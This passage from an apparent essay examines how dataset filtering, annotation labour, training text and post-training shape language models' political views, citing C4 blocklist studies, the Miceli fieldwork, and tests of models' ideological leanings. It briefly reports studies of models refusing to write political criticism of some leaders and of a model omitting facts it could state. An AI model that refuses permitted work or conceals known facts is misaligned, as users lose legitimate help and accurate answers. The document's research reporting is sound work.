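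The 65 models fit this explanation, but they also fit another, which is that researchers need a shared dataset to compare methods, so even those who disliked the old categories had a reason to keep them. Interviews like those Denton and colleagues propose could help distinguish between the two explanations. If habit was responsible, many researchers wouldn't have known that a cleaned version existed.

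### The blocklist behind C4

Language models learn from text that nobody has sorted into categories, so their developers mostly shape a dataset by leaving text out. Researchers at Google made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the web pages in Common Crawl, dropping every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, report that the list originally kept such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. The list contains slurs, but also ordinary words such as "sex".

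The list does more damage in a corpus than in a search engine. A user can still type a word that the engine doesn't suggest, but C4 drops any page that contains a listed word. Suppose two communities write pages of 50 sentences, and a listed word appears in 1 percent of the first community's sentences and 3 percent of the second's. Deleting only those sentences would remove 1 percent of the first community's text and 3 percent of the second's. Deleting whole pages leaves the first with 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61 percent of its pages and the second with 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22 percent.

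Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without its blocklist and found that the list disproportionately removed pages mentioning gay and lesbian people and pages written in African American and Hispanic varieties of English. Such differences are likely because the list includes words that outsiders use as slurs but members of a group may use among themselves.

This comparison is strong evidence about the filter's effect because the two versions differed in nothing else, but it doesn't show why the developers used the list. They may have taken a freely available one without looking at it closely. But as with the health software that predicted cost, an oversight is more likely to last if the people it harms aren't there to notice. One could test whether social relations mattered by asking developers who speak these dialects to clean the same pages and seeing whether they keep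 the list.

A dialect's share of a finished corpus is weaker evidence. Deas and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American Language in 12 openly available corpora, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts the dialect's share of documents in major datasets between 0.007 and 0.18 percent. The share would be low even without a filter, because many people who speak a dialect at home write web pages in standard English.

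### Newer filters

Developers now often use models to choose training text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method, in which a small language model trained on Wikipedia measures how surprising each document is. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is 50 for a document whose words the model gives a typical probability of 1 in 50, and 400 for one whose words it gives 1 in 400. With a cut-off of 200, developers would keep the first document and drop the second. This method removes gibberish, but could also remove a conversation between teenagers, because neither reads like Wikipedia.

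Other developers ask models to judge quality directly. The German project in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) favoured educational and informative pages and trained on them several times instead of adding more pages. This is efficient when good text is scarce. The project did not check its models for demographic bias, so its results don't show whether some groups' writing was judged low quality more often than others'.

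*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch corpus drawn mostly from edited and moderated sources with permissive licences. Its developers avoided Reddit and Common Crawl because of the offensive and outdated opinions there. Developers evidently have alternatives to web scraping, but editors and moderators also decide whose writing is included. Someone who writes only on internet forums is excluded whether developers leave out the forums or a blocklist removes the posts.

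Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on sentences from a 2024 edition of Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the C4 blocklist flagged 76.8 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list aimed mainly at racist and misogynist slurs flagged a smaller share of the transgender mentions (3.5 percent) than of the cisgender ones (5.7 percent). These percentages show how the filters differ in what they flag, but not how much writing about each group they would remove from the web as a whole.

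A high rate could also be correct if a group's name often appears in pornography or abuse. Stranisci and colleagues therefore asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5 percent of those that a filter had flagged. Two students are a small panel, and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the filters may do better on ordinary text. Even so, much of what they remove is probably harmless.

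The same study contains better evidence that a developer's circumstances matter. It tested three *guardrails*, models that block harmful requests and answers while a chatbot is in use, on 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged. When Meta's guardrail classified a sentence as unsafe, the reason was intellectual property in 34.7 percent of cases and privacy in 33.9 percent. For Alibaba's guardrail, the second most common reason was political sensitivity, at 22.8 percent. The sentences were the same and the models were similar in size, so the difference must come from how the developers defined harm and trained their models to detect it.

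Meta derived its categories from its own usage policy. A large American platform has reason to worry about copyright and privacy lawsuits, while a Chinese company has reason to worry about political censorship. Each company's relation to courts and government plausibly shaped its categories. But with only one guardrail from each company, we can't rule out that other differences between them explain the result. The case would be much stronger if several guardrails from each country divided in the same way.

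### Who decides what a label means

Social relations are easiest to observe in annotation, because someone gives the instructions and someone else has to follow them. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two companies that label pictures for clients. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid annotators the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia company used about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture. Miceli and colleagues conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers of larger annotation companies and staff at a Berlin firm that used labelled pictures.

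In one Sofia project, a client wanted to train a system to recognise faces on mobile phones. The client's instructions told annotators to mark each person as male or female, put them in an age group, and choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". Most of the annotators came from the Middle East, but the list had no category for Middle Eastern people. None of the annotators raised a question, and the one who managed the project found the work easy.

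Disputes went up a chain from annotator to reviewer, team leader, quality analyst and finally the client. A reviewer in Buenos Aires was once sure of an interpretation until the client rejected it, and concluded, "I had been wrong all along." Miceli and colleagues argue that annotators so rarely object because they come to see the client's categories as natural.

Workers may have absorbed the client's view of the seven ethnicities, but their lack of objections is weak evidence that they did. In another project, annotators outlined damage on photographs of cars. If they agreed with the client about where a scratch was, they may simply have seen it. Under this theory, workers give way when they disagree and have absorbed the client's view when they agree, so supporting it requires evidence other than their lack of objections.

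In a project in Buenos Aires, a large company asked several annotation firms to count the vehicles in video from a petrol station, planning to hire whichever did best. It gave them no categories, so workers at one firm chose cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then worried about whether a sports utility vehicle was a car. Their quality analyst told Miceli and colleagues that the team tried to guess what the client would value most. The client influenced the categories without specifying any, because the firm wanted the contract.

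Price also affected the data. To save time, the team had each annotator count only one type of vehicle, which meant nobody else would notice that person's mistakes. The analyst saw the problem but said the client wouldn't pay for a second check. If a client with a larger budget had paid for one, the counts would probably have been more accurate.

The fieldwork lacks a comparison of finished labels. In the car project, annotators also rated how severe the damage was, and the head of the Sofia firm believed the client was building a tool for insurers. An insurer and a driver may disagree about whether a dent is severe. Researchers could give the same annotators the same photographs with two sets of instructions, one written by insurers and the other by a drivers' association. Any consistent difference in the ratings would be an effect of who the client was.

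### When annotators' own backgrounds matter

Many other researchers have looked to the annotators themselves for the source of biased labels. Stranisci and colleagues cite studies in which hate speech detectors reproduced the stereotypes of the people who labelled the training data. This seems to contradict the fieldwork, since annotators who only carried out a client's wishes could not pass on their own stereotypes.

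Both effects can exist, and their relative size probably depends on how open the question is and who checks the answers. Suppose two groups of annotators label the same disputed comments. Without guidance, group X calls 60 percent of them offensive and group Y 40 percent. A client then sets a rule for these comments, and reviewers correct nine out of ten labels that break it.

| | Group X calls offensive | Group Y calls offensive | Gap |
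|---|---|---|---|
| No rule and no review | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Client's rule says they are offensive | 96% | 94% | 2 points |
| Client's rule says they are not | 6% | 4% | 2 points |

The result depends heavily on which group of annotators did the work, unless they had a rule to follow. With a rule, replacing the annotators changes the result by 2 points and replacing the client changes it by 90. Research projects that pay strangers online for their opinion of a comment resemble the first row, while the firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia resemble the other two rows.

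The two students in the study of filters also worked without a client's rule. They had to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, and they agreed 85 percent of the time. But they kept most sentences, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance. Their kappa was 0.46, which implies they would have agreed about 72 percent of the time by chance. Even two students on the same research team often disagreed on the harder cases.

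Salaried jobs do not necessarily give annotators more influence. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, many of them engineering graduates who hoped to move to work on AI itself. They had salaries and benefits, but their contracts lasted 12 to 18 months on average. When they met a daily target, the company raised it. Wang and colleagues also interviewed 10 managers and 12 engineers who used the data, and concluded that the interests of people higher up dictated the work.

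If annotators defer to clients because they depend on them, annotators who are hard to replace should defer less. A hospital consultant who labels scans can tell a client that its categories make no medical sense, and can afford to lose the contract. One could test this by comparing how often clients change their instructions after objections from doctors and from ordinary annotators.

Companies can also use models instead of annotators. In the German project, the developers put their definition of quality directly into the instructions for language models that judged web pages. This avoids relying on workers who could refuse the work or ask for higher pay, but the model still reflects the judgements of the developers and annotators who shaped it earlier. If it underrates a dialect, it may do so on every page, whereas a hundred human annotators would make different mistakes from one another.

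### Few suppliers

The choices made in a dataset matter more if many researchers use it. Bernard Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that machine-learning researchers relied heavily on datasets from a small number of elite institutions. Denton and colleagues add that ImageNet's success encouraged methods that need computing power and specialised hardware, which only large technology companies and major universities can afford.

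Concentration makes biases harder to detect. If 30 models share a dataset and all make the same mistake, their agreement can look like independent confirmation. Concentration doesn't show that the institutions supplying the datasets favour their own interests, and researchers may choose those datasets because they are good and free.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, made a dataset under different social relations. It collected recordings of spoken Māori from its own community to build speech recognition for the language, and kept control of the recordings instead of handing them to technology companies. Under its licence, the community is the data's guardian. Those relations clearly shaped the licence, since a company that scraped the same voices from the web would have had no reason to write it.

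The recordings themselves may also differ depending on who collects them. A broadcaster that knows its speakers might include more elders or local dialects than an outside firm would. A good test would compare its corpus with Māori recordings that an outside firm had collected for the same purpose. Comparing it with an English corpus would not settle the question, because the languages differ as well as the owners. If the voices in the two Māori collections were much the same, the social relations would have affected who controls the data but not what a model learns from them.

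### Do data simply reflect the world?

In 2020 a program for sharpening blurred faces turned out to make people look white. As Hanna and colleagues recount, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed this to the data. Timnit Gebru, then at Google, replied that researchers had to do more than collect better data. LeCun's explanation suggests a broader objection to looking for social relations in datasets. Perhaps data just reflect the world, and designers aren't responsible for what is in them.

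Some traces in datasets reflect relations in society at large, regardless of who the designers work for. Any team that collected all the nouns in English would have found slurs among them, and any team that collected American hospital bills would have found that Black patients' care cost less.

The objection fails when designers select what a dataset includes. The two versions of C4 came from the same web crawl, so the difference between them can't come from the world. Similarly, the ImageNet team removed 2,674 categories of people from the cleaned version it released in 2021, though those kinds of people still existed.

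Designers also have to decide which part of the world a dataset should reflect. Suppose a country holds 18 percent of the world's weddings but supplies 2 percent of the wedding pictures online. A dataset of 1,000 wedding pictures should include 180 from that country if the aim is to represent weddings and 20 if the aim is to represent the web, and either dataset would be accurate. ImageNet resembles the second. Yang and colleagues cite studies showing that most of the pictures in its competition set come from Europe and the United States. Smits and Wevers (2021) point out that relying on the photo-sharing site Flickr also ties a dataset to a particular period.

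Murray-Rust and colleagues answer a newer version of the objection, which is that language models learn from so many people's writing that they might seem to represent every perspective at once. They argue that a model has a particular position, which builds up in layers as people choose the text, rate the answers and write the instructions. The filters support their claim about the choice of text, since a corpus that has lost most of one community's pages can't represent everyone equally.

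Bias doesn't come only from data, so better data isn't always enough to remove it. The health software's records of cost were accurate, and the harm came from using cost as the target. Better data can still help with other problems, such as software that fails to recognise darker faces. When critics found this fault in IBM's software, the company assembled a more varied dataset of almost a million faces. According to Crawford and Paglen, it took the pictures from Flickr without the knowledge of the people in them. The new data may well have made the software more accurate for people with dark skin, but they had no say in whether IBM could use their faces.

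## Whose views language models express

Chatbots give political and moral opinions that nobody wrote out for them. These opinions could come from the makers who decide how a model should answer, the annotators who compare its answers, or the text it learned to predict.

These explanations make different predictions. If makers matter most, companies with different owners or governments should produce different models even when they train on the same text. If raters matter most, replacing them should change the answers even when their instructions stay the same. If the written record matters most, models trained on similar text should give similar answers no matter who built them, and one model may answer differently in different languages. The explanations overlap, because makers choose the text and hire the raters.

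### Nineteen models describe 3,991 people

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, provides the broadest evidence for the makers' explanation. The researchers tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They avoided asking for opinions directly because a model's answers to such questions often change with the wording.

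Instead, they chose 3,991 politically relevant people, all born after 1850 and each with a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations. They first asked a model to describe each person, for example with "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The model had to choose from five options ranging from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral. They repeated this in whichever of the six languages each model supported.

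They converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them over people with the same political tag, such as support for the European Union. If a model described five supporters of the EU positively (0.75) and five neutrally (0.5), its average for that tag would be 0.625. With 61 tags, each combination of model and language had 61 averages. The main difference between these combinations, between progressive pluralism and conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation.

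The views models expressed differed clearly by language. In English, French and Spanish, models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and the environment. In Russian they were more critical of the West, and in Chinese they were more favourable to supporters of the Chinese state. Views also differed by the region of the model's maker. Western models favoured much the same people as models did when using Western languages, and models from Arab countries differed most from the rest.

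Models from different companies in the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to people who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen favoured advocates of sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one. If so, the difference reflects each company's relation to its customers.

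The models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Few people would have grouped these companies that way by reputation, so this result fits less well with the explanation that models reflect their makers' views. Tijl De Bie, who co-wrote the study, said in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter at the scale at which people will use the models.

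### Why region, language and corpus are hard to separate

The study's most striking comparison was between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably, while the Chinese models gave much higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But the two groups differed in both who made the models and which language they answered in. Suppose the average ratings of Chinese officials were as follows.

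| | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| American models | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Chinese models | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The full difference is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. Half of it, 0.15, appears when American models answer in Chinese instead of English. Changing only the maker, in English, adds 0.05, and the remaining 0.10 appears only when both language and maker change. Buyl and colleagues could check for the effect of language because they used several languages, and they concluded that differences between the texts available in each language can't be the whole explanation.

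Even the 0.05 might not result from a political decision. A Chinese company probably trains on more Chinese text than an American one does, and what a model learns from that text can affect its answers in English. The company may have chosen the text only because its customers write in Chinese. Buyl and colleagues list text selection among the design choices that could be responsible, but say they did not try to identify causes.

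The second stage is also ambiguous because each model graded its own description. Two models could write the same paragraph about Snowden and rate it differently. Having one model grade all the descriptions would show whether the differences come from the writing or the grading.

Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, found that answers from GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama grouped more by language than by model. They asked each model 260 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of moral beliefs, in English, in the simplified Chinese characters of the mainland, and in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The result favours the written record as the source of the models' views, although a company that trained its model to be more careful in Chinese could produce some of the same pattern.

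### Who writes the written record

Governments influence what people can publish, so the text in a language isn't a fair sample of what its speakers think. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence from Chinese newsrooms to chatbots.

Researchers started with newspaper articles that followed government scripts and articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long runs of words with those articles. About 3.1 million documents did, which was 1.64 percent of the total but 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government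 or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have kept most of the copied text.

The team then gave Meta's Llama 2 extra pre-training on different sets of Chinese documents, followed each time by the same ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web pages and unscripted state-controlled news had a similar but weaker effect. When the team asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on scripted articles answered that it is not and mentioned "people's democracy".

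The unscripted news covered the same topics and dates as the scripted articles, so the extra effect probably comes from the state's wording. The relation between the Chinese state and its press can therefore affect a model whose maker has no connection with either. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from the state-coordinated articles, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data. Messing, a member of the team, reports that newer models complete such phrases at substantially higher rates, though they may simply memorise more text of every kind.

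Waight and colleagues also looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's media, the more favourable the models were to its government in that language. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The researchers accept that each of their results could have a more benign explanation, and base their argument on how well the results fit together.

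The influence of text is easier to see in Talkie, a model trained only on text published before 1931. The Economist tested it alongside 25 current models, using questions from the World Values Survey. According to the extracts in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), Talkie rated God as extremely important, described itself as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain" and put more weight on law and order than any current model. Its makers chose the cut-off date, but their own politics are unlikely to explain these answers.

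Even so, Talkie's answers were less traditional than those of people in Latin America and Africa today, as Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) points out. None of the other models matched those people's values either.

### Rival companies with similar leanings

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested six American and Chinese models on more than two dozen political questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had designed. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) explains that each answer could be at most 30 words and that a reporter recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post asked each question five more times to check that the answers were stable. Business Today gives the percentages for four of the models.

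| Maker | Only left-leaning | Both | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Google | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| xAI | 40% | 27% | 33% |

OpenAI and Google are both Californian companies whose models learned from overlapping web text, so neither regional politics nor the training text explains why their results differ so much. A company can evidently decide whether its model presents both sides. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context, and the 30-word limit may well have made some answers more one-sided, but Google's model nearly always presented both positions within the same limit.

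All four models gave more answers that were only left-leaning than answers that were only right-leaning. They include Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI. Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one, although Gab, the right-wing social network that built it, says it based the model on Christian values and conservative principles.

Gab's model, Arya, is the best evidence here against explaining a model's leanings by what its makers want. Gab had political and commercial reasons to produce a conservative model. If it adapted another company's model and couldn't afford to retrain it thoroughly, Arya's leanings might come from the original makers. What makers want could then still explain the leanings, but the relevant social relation would be Gab's dependence on a larger company.

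People explain the agreement between rival models differently. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested leaned left, and argued that such similar models probably draw on the same text. Why Evolution Is True attributes the same leaning in The Economist's results to liberal academics who train the models. Either could be right, because rival companies may hire similar people as well as use the same text.

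*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research in which base models, before any post-training, were often fairly neutral and post-trained ones were further left. It also cites research that found political leanings in the pre-training text. These findings are compatible because a base model can continue a conservative editorial in a conservative style and a liberal one in a liberal style, so its average may be neutral even if the text as a whole is not. Post-training then teaches it to write as a polite, helpful assistant, and people who write like that online may tend to be liberal. Fortier and colleagues found something similar with metaphors, which became much more uniform when the opening of a text imitated an assistant. If this also happens with politics, a company could produce a left-leaning model just by training it to be polite.

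### Chinese models with liberal answers

Some Chinese models express more socially liberal values than one would expect if models reflected their makers. On The Economist's map of values, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both went further than Sweden towards tolerance and self-expression. Il Post reports that Chinese models, with the exception of DeepSeek V3.2, were mostly progressive on abortion, gay marriage and American gun control.

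China allows abortion and bans most private gun ownership, so a Chinese model that supports both policies agrees with its government. China doesn't recognise gay marriage, so the model's answer on that issue is a better test of whether its views match government policy.

A defender of the makers' explanation can reply that Chinese companies intervene only where their government is likely to object. The Chinese models' answers rejected Taiwanese independence, as the government does. Belshaw's *So apparently I should be using ChatGPT* discusses a passage in which The Economist also reported that researchers had examined DeepSeek's reasoning and found that it left out facts it could state. If the facts are still in the model, it must have learned them from its training text, and the company probably suppressed them later.

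This reply is plausible, but if makers intervene on Taiwan and leave gay marriage alone, most of a Chinese model's moral views come from something other than their intervention. The reply also implies that Chinese and American models should differ mainly on subjects the Chinese government cares about. Researchers could test this by having specialists in Chinese politics rank a long list of subjects by sensitivity, and then asking the same models about each one.

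Differences between models from the same company are harder to explain by the company's ideology. The investor Tunguz noticed that on The Economist's chart, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the scale from secular to traditional. DeepSeek had the same owners and was under the same government throughout. A change in its data or post-training, perhaps made for reasons unrelated to ideology, seems a more likely explanation than a change in the company's religious views.

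### Refusing to criticise autocrats

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) reported a pattern that seems to fit none of the three explanations. The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, the board tested ten models from five American companies and DeepSeek by asking for flyers and poems criticising governments or their leaders. The models refused 14 percent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict it.

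The board sent its requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so the restrictive laws didn't apply. Some models said they had a policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, but wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles.

The refusals probably don't mean that American companies sympathise with autocrats. When the board asked for opinions instead of flyers, the models that gave one were more likely to recommend supporting a government if it allowed free speech. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in repressive countries, but usually because of the danger to the protester. Their opinions about whom to support therefore seem fairly democratic, even though a count of refusals would make them look soft on autocrats.

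The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause of the refusals, and warns that a model's stated reason for refusing is not reliable evidence. The refusals could come from training that discourages dangerous advice, from text in which criticism of certain leaders is rare, or from deliberate restrictions. One could start to separate these explanations by asking a model for flyers against the King of Thailand, some for a march in Bangkok and others for a march in Sydney. If the refusals come from training against dangerous advice, they should be less frequent for Sydney. Refusals like these help to shield the leaders from criticism, so they are a functional trace of repressive government even if no government asked for them.

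### How the test affects the result

Many researchers measure models' political leanings with the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on one scale from economic left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. Respondents choose from a fixed set of answers and cannot explain their choices. People rarely ask chatbots questions in that form, and a model's choice can depend on the order of the options.

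*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* addresses part of this problem by using 11 wordings of every statement in 14 languages. It still found that larger models were consistently closer to the libertarian left, although the results varied considerably between languages and model families. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of how stable such scores are, notes that small models may score near the centre because they barely respond to what a statement says, and a model that answered at random would look moderate.

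If wording explains most of the variation in the scores, comparisons between makers are unreliable, but the overall leaning may still hold. Suppose two models take the test with four different wordings, and negative scores are left-leaning. Model A scores −6, −4, −2 and 0, and model B scores −5, −3, −1 and 1. The wordings account for 95 percent of the variance and the difference between the models for 5 percent. A researcher who used one wording for A and another for B could easily get their order wrong. But seven of the eight scores are zero or below, and both averages are clearly left-leaning.

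Refusals can also distort a score. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions in two political quizzes. Suppose a model gives 30 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones, and refuses 60 questions. Its answers are 75 percent left-leaning if the researcher drops the refusals, but only 30 percent if the researcher counts them as neutral answers.

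The task can even reverse the result. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles and measured the politics of their summaries. Summaries from two of Google's Gemma 3 models were 63 and 66 percent right-leaning. Meta's Llama 3 models leaned moderately to the right, and the smaller Qwen 2.5 models leaned left. Google's models have been progressive in descriptions of politicians, balanced in short answers and right-leaning in news summaries. The models differed as well as the tasks, but no single one of these tests is enough to infer Google's politics.

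"Left" also depends on where the researcher puts the centre. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden studied how six models handled political questions. Karlgren (2026) reports in *Forskare* that five ended up in the middle and one deviated strongly. The same answers that put a model in the middle of Swedish politics could easily count as left-wing in the United States.

### The same model before and after post-training

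Finished models differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of post-training. A better experiment would give copies of one base model different post-training and compare their answers. Any difference would have to come from the post-training, because every copy had the same pretraining data.

Mind Matters (2024) reports that David Rozado fine-tuned a model towards chosen political positions and found this fairly easy, with modest computing power and little training data. This shows that developers can deliberately shift a model's politics, but not that the companies behind ordinary chatbots have done so.

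Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven models from seven companies, each both as a base model and after its maker's post-training. They wrote 79 short scenarios of conflict between two unnamed countries, such as one in which a military aircraft enters foreign airspace and the other side shoots it down. They filled in the names from a list of eight countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted *less* justifiably, and swapped the roles and the order of the names, so that a model that always picked the first country would not appear to favour anyone. For their main results they used the 31 scenarios in which the two questions usually gave consistent answers.

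They measured favour towards China in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing China and that of choosing the other country. Zero is neutral, and 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. These are the results in English for the four Chinese companies.

| Model | Base | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
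| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, all moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. In total, six of the seven models moved toward their maker's side.

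Qwen is strong evidence that post-training can create a national preference in a commercial model. It also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", over one with an English-sounding name, "Bretherland", so it wasn't just repeating facts about the real China. Instructing it to answer as neutrally as possible weakened the preference but did not remove it.

The general pattern is less secure. Seven tosses of a fair coin would give a split of six to one or more extreme about one time in eight. A test that also used the size of each change gave stronger support (p = 0.032), but that result owes a lot to Qwen's large change. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. GLM's base model was so unlike the others at the start that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already had some post-training. Mistral's base model almost never gave either permitted answer, so its starting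 point means little.

The response format also affected these results. When Bladon and Bent let the models write a sentence or two of explanation before choosing, Qwen's preference fell from 2.91 to 0.84, and its final answers were almost evenly divided. GLM went from near neutral to −2.47, clearly against China. A forced choice without reasoning may detect a preference that the model would hardly show in conversation, or miss one that it would show.

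Bladon and Bent conclude that national bias comes from post-training rather than from the training text, while Waight and colleagues showed that text alone can make a model more favourable to a government. The findings are compatible because Waight and colleagues changed the text and kept the post-training the same, whereas Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training. The two studies also measured different things. A model could describe the Chinese government in flattering terms because of its training text, but take China's side in an imaginary border dispute only after post-training.

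### The missing evidence about raters

Bladon and Bent can't say which part of post-training changed the models, because the companies don't disclose enough about it. They also can't tell whether anyone intended the change. Alibaba might have trained Qwen to side with China, or its raters might have preferred such answers without being told to.

The limited evidence suggests that raters influence how a model talks about groups of people. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* describes research in which models showed little open prejudice when a prompt mentioned race, but substantial prejudice when the prompt only hinted at it through African American English. This was especially true of models trained with human feedback, which reduced open prejudice but not the hidden kind. Raters can reward only what they see, so they may teach a model which statements are acceptable without changing its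 other associations. But written guidelines could have the same effect, and the annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia mostly followed their clients' rules.

Researchers could separate the influence of raters from that of makers by training one base model under two sets of guidelines, one from a Chinese company and one from an American company. A group of raters in each country would work under both sets, producing four models. If the models differed mainly by guidelines, the makers' explanation would be right about post-training, and the raters would be passing on the makers' views. If they differed mainly by raters, the raters' explanation would be right. Repeating the experiment with a second base model, trained on different text, would also test the influence of the written record. None of the studies described here changed the raters while keeping the guidelines fixed, so the raters' explanation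 is so far the least tested of the three.

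## Designers' intentions and the interests of the groups they serve

A company can produce a model with views that nobody there wanted it to have, and a design can benefit a group that its designers did not intend to help. Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes a machine, developed by researchers at the University of California, that harvested a row of tomatoes in a single pass. Plant breeders developed tougher tomatoes to survive it. The machine cut harvesting costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 to 600, although output rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

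The machines cost more than $50,000 each, which helps explain why so many growers disappeared. If a $50,000 machine saves $6 a ton, not counting its purchase price, a grower with 10,000 tons a year saves $60,000 and recovers the price within a year, while a grower with 500 tons saves $3,000 a year and needs almost 17 years. The small grower can keep paying people to pick tomatoes, but has to sell them at a price that reflects the large growers' lower costs.

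Winner cites two sociologists, William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the tomato harvester and concluded that its developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. He argues that such cases are neither intended nor unintended, because agricultural research had favoured large businesses for decades and the harvester continued the pattern. Zielinski, in *Do Tomatoes (Still) Have Politics?*, argues that the politics of tomatoes were more intentional than Winner thought and were deeply linked to racism. That would make the harvester less puzzling, whereas Friedland and Barton's conclusion leaves unexplained how a design could serve an interest that nobody involved meant to serve.

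### Elster's demand for a mechanism

Large growers could have benefited from the harvester by luck. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, gives the example of a nose, which holds up spectacles but doesn't exist for that reason. The view that universities kept developing such machines *because* large growers benefited is a functional explanation, like Cohen's claim that production relations last because they help productive power grow.

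The social theorist Jon Elster thought that Marxists used these explanations far too freely, and in 1979 he set five conditions for them. Applied to the harvester, they are:

1. Research on large machines makes large growers richer.
2. This is good for the growers.
3. The researchers don't intend it.
4. The growers don't recognise it, or at least don't realise that the research is the cause.
5. The growers' gains keep the research going, through some chain of causes that involves the growers.

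Elster complained that social scientists usually assumed the fifth condition held without showing it. The harvester case probably fails the fourth condition, since growers who saved money on every ton would almost certainly have noticed the benefit. If they then pressed the university for more machines, their self-interest would be an ordinary explanation for the research.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022), Cohen agreed in reply that a mechanism improves a functional explanation, but denied that an explanation without one is necessarily bad. Nineteenth-century Darwinians could say that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, long before genetics explained how birds inherit such bones.

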